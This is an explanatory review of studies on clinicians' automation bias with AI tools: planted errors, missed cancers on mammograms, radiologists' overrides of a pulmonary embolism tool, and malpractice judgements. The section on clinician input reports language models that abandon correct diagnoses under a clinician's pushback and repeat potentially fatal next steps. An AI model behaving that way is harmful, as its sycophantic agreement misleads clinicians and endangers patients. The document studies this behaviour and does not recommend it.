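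Three graders scored the doctors' lists of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice the doctors had seen. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

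These averages understate the effect of the errors because only three of the six cases contained one. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the group offered flawed advice scored about 23 points lower on the three with errors. The averages also include doctors who didn't use the chatbot, which was optional. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it.

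Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results cannot show whether the training helped, only that it did not prevent the problem. No group worked without AI, so the doctors given flawed advice may still have done better than they would have alone.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

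### Cancers the software did not mark

An AI tool can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The researchers used the tool's real errors instead of planting their own. The 60 mammograms included 14 showing cancers that the tool had failed to mark and 14 normal ones on which it had marked something suspicious.

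| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool missed: share the readers caught | 71% | 39% |
| Normal mammograms the tool marked: share the readers cleared | 21% | 39% |

With the tool's help, the readers did much worse on cancers it missed but better on normal mammograms it wrongly flagged. These normal mammograms were evidently hard to read, since unaided readers wrongly flagged almost four in five of them. The tool's low scores may also have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. The tool put three marks on it but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and with its help only two readers marked anything.

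All the readers worked without AI first, so practice may partly explain why they raised fewer false alarms with AI. Practice is unlikely to explain why they also missed more cancers.

Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes paused less often when the tool had missed a cancer, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without AI. Lead author Adnan Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the undetected cancers to this reduced search. A 6% drop seems small beside the fall in sensitivity, so readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool hadn't marked them.

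The same change in gaze can make a search efficient if the tool has marked the right place. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and that they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Taib's test set also contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, so the study cannot show whether the tool does more harm than good overall.

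In an earlier experiment from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the scores came from a new AI product. The first ten scores were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results.

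| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

False alarms can be hard to dismiss. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers accepted 70% of the AI's misses and at least 70% of its false alarms.

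### Why some errors are easier to catch

The intensive care doctors caught most of the bad advice, but the doctors reading mammograms or using a chatbot missed much of it. The size of the error is one likely reason. A dose several times too high looks wrong to anyone who knows the usual range, while a wrong diagnosis can fit most of the facts of a case. When the AI fails to mark a cancer, the reader sees nothing to question. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that, because they used extreme doses, their study may overstate how well doctors would stop unsafe advice in practice.

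Another difference is that the intensive care doctors had to state a dose before they saw the AI's. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show how much this mattered. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the order directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 153 primary care doctors to suggest up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some doctors gave their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's diagnoses first, then reconsidered with them hidden.

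Final accuracy was about the same whether or not doctors saw the AI's advice first. But seeing it first raised the share of doctors whom the researchers called deferential, meaning that they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. The rise was largest, at 19 percentage points, among doctors who received explanations written by a language model. Each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had about 19 doctors, so that rise represents only about four doctors.

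Xu and colleagues also report that the AI's errors barely affected the doctors, and conclude that experienced doctors are resilient. The task was too hard to show this convincingly. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of photographs, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Medical students provide better evidence, because they did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. Lead author Orson Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence.

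A separate experiment with 623 members of the public shows how fluent explanations can mislead. Participants had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles with the help of an AI that was right 83% of the time.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and its confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
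| The same, explained by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. It increased the gain from good advice by 4.8 points and the loss from bad advice by 6.5 points. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, such explanations improve accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. They therefore help on average with most current tools, but they don't help people spot when the tool is wrong.

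Human advice can mislead people too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate under either label.

### Rejecting advice that was right

Clinicians can also err when the AI is right, a mistake that gets less attention. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn into cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists judged videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. In 16% of 1,034 decisions, the examiner gave the wrong answer even though the AI was right.

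The published counts show how poorly the examiners told good advice from bad.

| | Decisions | Examiner gave the AI's answer once it was shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, examiner wrong without it | 240 | 86 (36%) |
| AI wrong, examiner right without it | 70 | 20 (29%) |

When the AI contradicted them, examiners were only slightly more likely to adopt its answer if it was right than if it was wrong. Their final answer contradicted the AI's 220 times, and they were right in 55 of these cases (25%). The AI was right in 85% of all decisions, so the examiner was bound to be wrong in most disagreements.

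In interviews, many examiners could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said that it "did not feel right". Gut feeling added information when Flemish doctors examined feverish children, but here it mostly led examiners to reject good advice. The examiners watched the same videos that the AI analysed, so there was no worried parent or unusual cry to pick up on.

The AI's highlighting stayed on the lesion continuously for more than three seconds in 82% of the changes from a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. Examiners might have avoided some of these errors by giving less weight to flickering highlights, and a tool could show its uncertainty more directly.

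### Remedies

A successor to the chatbot trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a warning system. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the advice for three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

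That is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost to planted errors in the first trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The result does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, because a researcher inserts a mistake that ChatGPT did not make, and a second model would probably not make it either. When ChatGPT gets a difficult case wrong by itself, other models trained on similar text may agree with it, and the light could be green.

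The evidence on whether explanations help clinicians use AI advice is mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing the cause of acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced accuracy by 9.1 percentage points and the explanations did not help clinicians see the bias. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation has been found to change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

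Making an unaided judgement first takes little effort, and several researchers recommend it. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, puts it first in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* He also suggests that trainees write one line each time they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, the notes would show where the tool fails in their department. Doraiswamy and Benioff give similar advice about an AI tool for brain scans, which helped experts find subtle damage but raised false alarms.

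The order in which the AI and the clinician give their opinions may matter less when the AI's advice is good. Everett, Bunning and Chen tested a chatbot with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave the second opinion and 75% with conventional resources. They did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial does not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

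Since the mammogram readers coped better with false alarms than with misses, Taib's team suggest setting such tools to miss fewer cancers. But they also warn against adding marks, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on cases from its own patients, because a software update can change a tool's accuracy without anyone noticing.

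### When the clinician's opinion changes the AI's

A doctor who forms an opinion before consulting an AI should be careful about sharing it with the AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight language models, counting different reasoning settings as separate versions. Each version first worked on each case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

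Despite the instruction, the AI's answers moved towards the clinician's. When the AI was given an expert's list of diagnoses, the share of its answers that included at least three diagnoses from that list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on material from real clinicians working with AI, the equivalent share rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

An expert's list made the AI 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis. Some of this gain was copying, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the AI included it 5.4 points less often, on average, than when working alone. The loss ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting. The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps. Experts judged some of these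 steps potentially fatal. In 20 attempts, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues then had the clinician argue against the AI's diagnosis. When GPT-4o had chosen the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, it switched every time. When it had chosen the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97% of the time. A switch by GPT-4o is therefore almost no evidence that the clinician is right, with a likelihood ratio of 100/97, or about 1.03. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 switched 26% to 28% of the time when the clinician was right and 6% to 7% when the clinician was wrong, a ratio of roughly four. A switch by GPT-5 is stronger evidence, but it kept its wrong diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the clinician was right.

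A doctor who is unsure about rejecting one tool's advice might ask a chatbot for a second opinion. If the doctor mentions their own view and the chatbot agrees, the doctor may wrongly treat that agreement as an independent opinion. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, and the results varied so much between models that a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

Lopez and colleagues found that adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes restored most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading lists in the three models they tested, and kept the benefit of expert lists. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

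They recommend asking a model that conforms easily for its opinion before telling it yours. A clinic can do this and still follow the advice to let the doctor judge first. The doctor writes down a diagnosis, gives the AI the facts of the case without it, and then compares it with the AI's. The two opinions are hard to keep completely independent if the AI reads the whole medical record, because the tests a doctor has ordered may reveal what the doctor suspects.

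### Losing the skill to disagree

All these safeguards require doctors who can judge well without the AI, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it to help find polyps. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

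If the two groups of patients were alike, that drop means endoscopists found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed, or the endoscopists may have been busier in the later period. It also cannot show whether the endoscopists lost skill or made less effort because they had grown used to having help. Either would make an endoscopist less likely to spot a growth that the AI had missed.

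The Barrett's study was more reassuring, though it covered a much shorter time. Examiners who judged videos with AI and then without it became less confident but no less accurate. Roser and colleagues note that there is little long-term research on how AI affects endoscopists' training and performance.

Wrong advice may also interfere with how doctors learn from experience. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, gave physicians a fictional AI system that wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians, whatever their opinion of AI, gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective in them. They had produced evidence that seemed to confirm a mistake, like the typhoid doctor who infected the patients he had picked out.

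Skill loss and automation bias could reinforce each other. In the dermatology experiment, doctors who were right only when the AI was right had done worse before seeing its advice. If relying on AI makes doctors less accurate on their own, they may defer to it more and get less practice at disagreeing. Having them assess some cases without AI would keep them in practice and let the hospital check whether their unaided accuracy was falling.

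## Pulmonary embolism scans: radiologists' overrides in hospital practice

Radiologists may override an AI tool more or less often after years of using it, and a short experiment with planted errors cannot show which. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows one approved tool through five years of ordinary use in an American hospital system.

The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Doctors who suspect one order a CT scan with a dye that makes blood vessels appear white, and the radiologist searches hundreds of images for a dark gap where a clot blocks the dye. More than 30% of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who are treated, usually with blood thinners.

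The study covered 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, signed off by 389 radiologists at eight sites. The three largest sites, which did three-quarters of the scans, began using the AI in August and September 2019, and the other five joined between July 2020 and July 2022. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use this staggered rollout to compare sites that had the AI with sites still without it. They have not yet done so, and their current results cannot establish whether the AI caused what happened after it arrived.

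When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a preview image highlighting the suspicious area. Other scans keep their place and get a grey marker. The researchers used software to extract the radiologist's diagnosis from the final report, then checked whether it matched the AI's yes-or-no result.

Many radiologists may have made up their minds before seeing the AI's result, so a match between the two does not mean that the radiologist followed the AI. The typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived in 99.7% of cases, and moved the cursor over the AI's preview image for only about a third of alerts.

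### Two directions of override

The researchers had both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis for 53,880 scans. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, so each could be off by two or three.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist diagnosed no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 4,806 | 938 | 5,744 |
| AI flagged nothing | 846 | 47,290 | 48,136 |

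Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. These are averages across radiologists; counting every scan equally gives 83.7% and 98.2%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones.

The same gap would appear if radiologists never looked at the AI's results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a clot, and the AI and the radiologist each independently find 90% of clots and raise a false alarm on 2% of the other scans. The radiologist would agree with 97% of the AI's negative results but only 75% of its flags, because clots are uncommon, so false alarms make up a large share of the flags. In the study, radiologists overrode the AI almost as often by adding a clot (846 times) as by rejecting one (938 times).

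### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. In the first year, the 5% who disagreed most rejected at least about 65%. That cut-off fell to 30% by the second year and rose to about 50% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later returned to more independent judgement.

Chance probably explains part of the spread, because many radiologists saw very few flags. The less busy half, 85 radiologists, read 1,920 scans in total. At the average rate, those scans would include only about 205 flags. Even if every radiologist rejected flags at the same underlying rate of 16.3%, about one in eight of those with four flags would reject two or more, and about half would reject none.

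Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.037), but it was one of several comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely. The study does not show whether the women were right to accept more. Neither years since medical school nor the number of scans read was clearly linked to rejecting flags. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts and 15.4% at night, a difference that could be due to chance.

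There was a less obvious link between how often radiologists inspected the AI's preview image and how often they disagreed with the AI. The researchers sorted 153 radiologists into four groups.

| Share of alerts whose image the radiologist inspected | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 19.1% |
| 17.8% | 12.3% |
| 26.3% | 9.1% |
| 44.5% | 19.2% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group ignored the alerts, while the last examined them critically and found reasons to reject them. Alternatively, radiologists may have opened the image to see what the AI had marked because they already doubted the flag. Either way, two radiologists with the same rejection rate may need different help. One may be missing useful evidence, while the other may have noticed errors, such as the AI mistaking a lymph node for a clot. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary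 embolism detection* illustrates that mistake.

### Patients who had a second scan

The researchers used later scans to judge who was right, because neither the AI result nor the radiologist's report can establish that. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The AI and the radiologist had disagreed on the first scan for only 74 of these patients. The table uses counts calculated from the published percentages and test statistics.

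| Who saw a clot on the first scan | Patients with a second scan | Second scan: neither saw a clot | Second scan: both did | Second scan: only the radiologist did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist only | 48 | 26 | 7 | 15 |
| AI only | 26 | 17 | 8 | 1 |

Of the 48 second scans done after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, 26 (54%) were read as clear by both the radiologist and the AI. The first diagnosis may have been a false alarm, perhaps because the patient moved or the dye spread unevenly, or the clot may have been real and dissolved after treatment. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both detected a clot the first time, they agreed on one again in only 36.1% of second scans, so a clear second scan is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong.

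The 15 patients in whom only the radiologist saw a clot both times are equally hard to interpret. The second radiologist may have read the first report and looked for the same clot, and the AI may have missed the same small clot twice.

Of the 26 second scans done after a radiologist had rejected a flag, 8 showed a clot that both the radiologist and the algorithm detected, and the radiologist alone diagnosed a clot on one more. Some of these patients may have had a clot all along, and others may have developed one later. The second scans are also a skewed sample, because only about 5% of patients with a rejected flag had one within 30 days, and those patients probably had symptoms that had continued or got worse.

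The researchers also compared deaths within 30 days with those among patients in whom neither the radiologist nor the AI saw a clot. Mortality was 3.4 percentage points higher when both saw one, 4.0 points higher when only the AI did and 5.5 points higher when only the radiologist did. If the radiologists' extra diagnoses had mostly been false alarms in otherwise healthy people, those patients should have died no more often than patients with clear scans. However, very ill patients may find it harder to lie still or hold their breath, which makes a scan difficult to read, so disagreements may be more common among patients already likely to die.

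The extra deaths after rejected flags could have occurred even if most rejections were correct. If an untreated clot raised the risk of death from about 5% to 30% and the patients were otherwise alike, deaths would rise by 4 percentage points if only about one rejected flag in six were a real clot. This is only a rough guide, because the patients probably differed in other ways and disputed clots may be smaller and less deadly than average.

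It is also unclear from deaths among all patients whether the AI helped. Thirty-day mortality was 4.34% before each site introduced it and 5.13% afterwards, though one-year mortality barely changed. The later period included the pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at a little over three and a half hours while the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. The researchers think the AI may have made the work more efficient, but staffing changes could also explain this. In a 2026 presentation described in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Michelle Li of Yale University reported that AI triage of these scans improved neither reporting times nor patients' length of stay.

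### Whether the overrides did more good than harm

Whether the overrides pass the action-threshold test depends on what share of the flags radiologists rejected, and of the clots they added, were real. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot give either share because so few patients had a second scan.

Another American health system, Northwell Health, had specialist chest radiologists review every disagreement between the AI and the radiologist in 32,501 scans. Iversen (2026) reports in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* that the specialists sided with the radiologist on 85.6% of the AI flags the radiologist had rejected and 89.8% of the clots the AI had not flagged.

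Adding clots that the algorithm had not flagged very likely did more good than harm. About 90 of every 100 added clots were real, so the additions were worthwhile unless treating someone needlessly is about nine times as bad as missing a clot. It is much less certain that rejecting the algorithm's flags did more good than harm. About 14 of every 100 rejected flags were real clots, so the rejections were worthwhile only if missing a clot is less than about six times as bad as treating someone needlessly. If it is ten times as bad, the rejections did more harm than good, even though about 86% of them were correct.

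An earlier analysis of the same scans was less favourable to the radiologists. Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reports from a 2024 conference that the AI was right in 23% of all disagreements, about twice the final figure. It was right in 37% of the disagreements where it had flagged a clot. At that rate, rejecting the flags would be worthwhile only if a missed clot were less than 1.7 times as bad as needless treatment. Neither news report explains the revision.

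Overall, radiologists' overrides still look much better than always following the AI. If Northwell's final percentages applied to the 53,880 scans in the larger study, the radiologists would have found about 760 clots that the AI missed and dismissed about 800 false alarms. But they would also have missed about 135 clots that the AI found and added about 86 false alarms. A hospital could keep most of the benefit and reduce the harm by asking a second radiologist to look at rejected flags. A second look is far less burdensome than needless treatment, so it is worthwhile even when a clot is much less likely.

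### Why rejections became rarer

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Over the same period, they consistently reported clots on 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had not flagged.

Radiologists may have learned from patients' later results that the flags were usually right. They may also have become more deferential and accepted wrong flags along with right ones, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations and add a third, that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

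If learning alone explains the drop in rejections, the radiologists must have been wrong surprisingly often at the start. They went from rejecting 30 of every 100 flags to rejecting 12. Assuming the AI stayed the same, all 18 newly accepted flags could be correct only if at least 18 of the original 30 rejections (60%) were missed clots. At Northwell, 14% of rejected flags were real clots in the final analysis and 37% in the earlier one. Northwell's scans date from 2021 to 2023, so these figures may not apply to radiologists who had just started using such a tool.

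Learning and deference would both have raised the number of diagnoses. The AI flagged about 107 of every 1,000 scans on average, so accepting 88% of flags instead of 70% should have added about 19 diagnoses per 1,000 scans, or nearly two percentage points. The researchers saw no discernible change in the share of scans with a diagnosed clot. That share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so a rise of this size could have gone unnoticed, but its apparent absence is a reason to suspect that something besides the radiologists' behaviour changed.

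The tool may have improved. The researchers report better integration with the radiologists' software and say the core function stayed the same, but they do not report how accurate the flags were each year. If false alarms became rarer, radiologists would reject fewer flags even if their trust in the AI had not changed.

The set of hospitals also changed. The researchers counted years from the first rollout in 2019, so the first-year figure comes almost entirely from the three largest sites, while later figures include sites that had only recently started. The yearly average seems to weight each site equally, regardless of how many scans it did. Some of the fall could reflect new sites with lower rejection rates. Following the same radiologists from year to year would show how much.

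Researchers could separate the other explanations by running one fixed version of the AI on scans from every year and checking whether radiologists' agreement with it still rose. Experts who did not know the AI's answer or the original report would then need to review a random sample of its flags, including those the radiologists accepted.

| Explanation | Correct flags that radiologists reject | False flags that radiologists accept | Share of the tool's flags that are false |
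|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Fewer | No more than before | Unchanged |
| Growing deference | Fewer | More | Unchanged |
| Better tool | Same proportion | Same proportion | Lower |

Northwell's review could not show whether radiologists deferred to the AI, because the specialists examined only scans on which the two disagreed. If a radiologist and the AI made the same mistake, no specialist reviewed the scan.

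A study plan published in 2026, *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, describes part of what is needed. The researchers will run the AI on scans from the 12 months before their hospital adopts it, then compare these with scans from the following 12 months. Radiologists could not have seen the AI's answers in the first year, so their disagreements with it will show how often two independent readings differ. Expert chest radiologists will also review some of the earlier scans, with and without clots. One year of use will be too short to show the kind of change Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found, but the same method would work over a longer period.

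### How radiologists weigh AI evidence

Hospital data rarely show what a radiologist would have thought without the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured this in an experiment with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment used AI from 2019 and, according to its registry entry, Agarwal's *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), took place in early 2022. The AI's accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but radiologists may still make the errors in reasoning that the experiment revealed.

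The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with the AI's estimated probabilities, with the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. Most read each patient's X-ray once. A group of 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then with it. The main analysis covered cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Definitive tests for these are often unavailable, so the researchers treated the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

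The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates with the radiologists' would have reached 0.88. Showing radiologists the AI's estimates moved their answers 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, so the history gave them useful information that the AI lacked.

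Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it estimated a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Those who were unsure without the AI also did better with it, while those who were already confident that an abnormality was absent did worse.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. In terms of odds, it is

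final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence)^b

Someone who weighs the evidence correctly has b and d equal to 1. The radiologists' d was close to 1, but their b was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

The second error was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's. Both come from the same X-ray, so a shadow that worries the radiologist will often raise the AI's estimate too, and that estimate adds less information than it seems to. The cystic nodule example in the first section involved the same mistake of counting one piece of evidence twice.

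The two errors can combine in a surprising way. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20% (odds of 0.25) and would act above 30%. The AI's result has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own, but only 1.5 for someone who has already seen the shadow. With b set at 0.5, these invented numbers give the following results.

| How the radiologist uses the AI's result | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
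|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1.5 | 27% |
| Gives it too little weight | 1.2 | 23% |
| Gives it too little weight and treats it as independent | 2 | 33% |

The radiologist in the last row gives the AI too little weight but is still swayed too far by it, because the evidence looks much stronger than it is. As a result, the AI turns a correct decision not to act into a wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that too little weight alone could not do this, because a radiologist who made only that error would move in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI could only help.

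### One reader for each scan

If radiologists combine evidence badly, a hospital might do better not to have them combine it. Agarwal and colleagues considered a form of deferral in which a system uses the AI's estimate to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who can see the estimate. For each possible estimate, they chose the option with the lowest total cost of wrong decisions and radiologists' time.

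Most cases went to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. The AI can save time on cases where it is confident and accurate, and radiologists may do better on uncertain cases without an AI estimate that is likely to mislead them. The researchers found that many more cases should go to radiologists with AI if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly. The participants had 50 practice examples of the AI's output, whereas the typical radiologist in the embolism study received 239 alerts. More experience may help, but only if radiologists find out which alerts were right.

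The case for using one reader depends on how accurate the AI is at the task. If the hospitals in the embolism study had let the AI alone decide every scan it did not flag, they would have lost the 846 diagnoses that only radiologists made. At Northwell's rate of correct additions, they would have missed about 14 real clots per 1,000 scans. A newer tool might miss far fewer, but a hospital would need to measure that before letting it decide those scans alone.

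Radiologists and AI can also do much better together than Agarwal and colleagues found. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, which used scans from three centres, the AI alone made 43 errors, mostly false alarms, and radiologists alone made 29, mostly missed clots. Together they made seven. Errors may be easier to correct when the two make different kinds, because a radiologist can dismiss a lymph node the AI has marked and look again at a clot they had overlooked.

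## Liability and responsibility when a clinician rejects AI advice

A radiologist who rejects an AI system's correct flag may have to answer for it to the patient, the hospital or a court. Legal scholars usually discuss this using the hypothetical case of Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor consults the hospital's AI system, which recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms Ella.

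Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that US malpractice law tends to favour the established standard of care. A doctor who followed an AI's advice to give an unusual dose would therefore run a greater legal risk than one who gave the usual dose, even if the unusual dose suited the patient better. If they are right, the law would encourage doctors to reject AI advice whenever it departs from normal practice.

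### How jurors and medical experts judge Ella's doctor

In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this prediction on US adults eligible for jury service. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors from four German university hospitals. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

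Each participant read one of four versions of the story and imagined deciding a lawsuit as a juror or, if they were a doctor, as a medical expert. They learned that the treatment had caused Ella's decline, so they only had to judge whether the doctor in the story had acted reasonably. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

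| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose Ella received | US adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

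All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. Compared with accepting that advice, rejecting it lowered the rating by 0.71 points among US adults (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.97), 0.72 among German doctors (0.14 to 1.30) and 0.51 among German adults (0.27 to 0.76). When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, no group clearly preferred accepting or rejecting it. The 2021 experiment found the same pattern, though its three authors also worked on the replication.

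Giving the dose that the AI recommended raised the American ratings by about 0.4 points, and giving the standard dose raised them by about 0.3. These effects add together when the AI recommends the standard dose and nearly cancel out when it recommends a different one.

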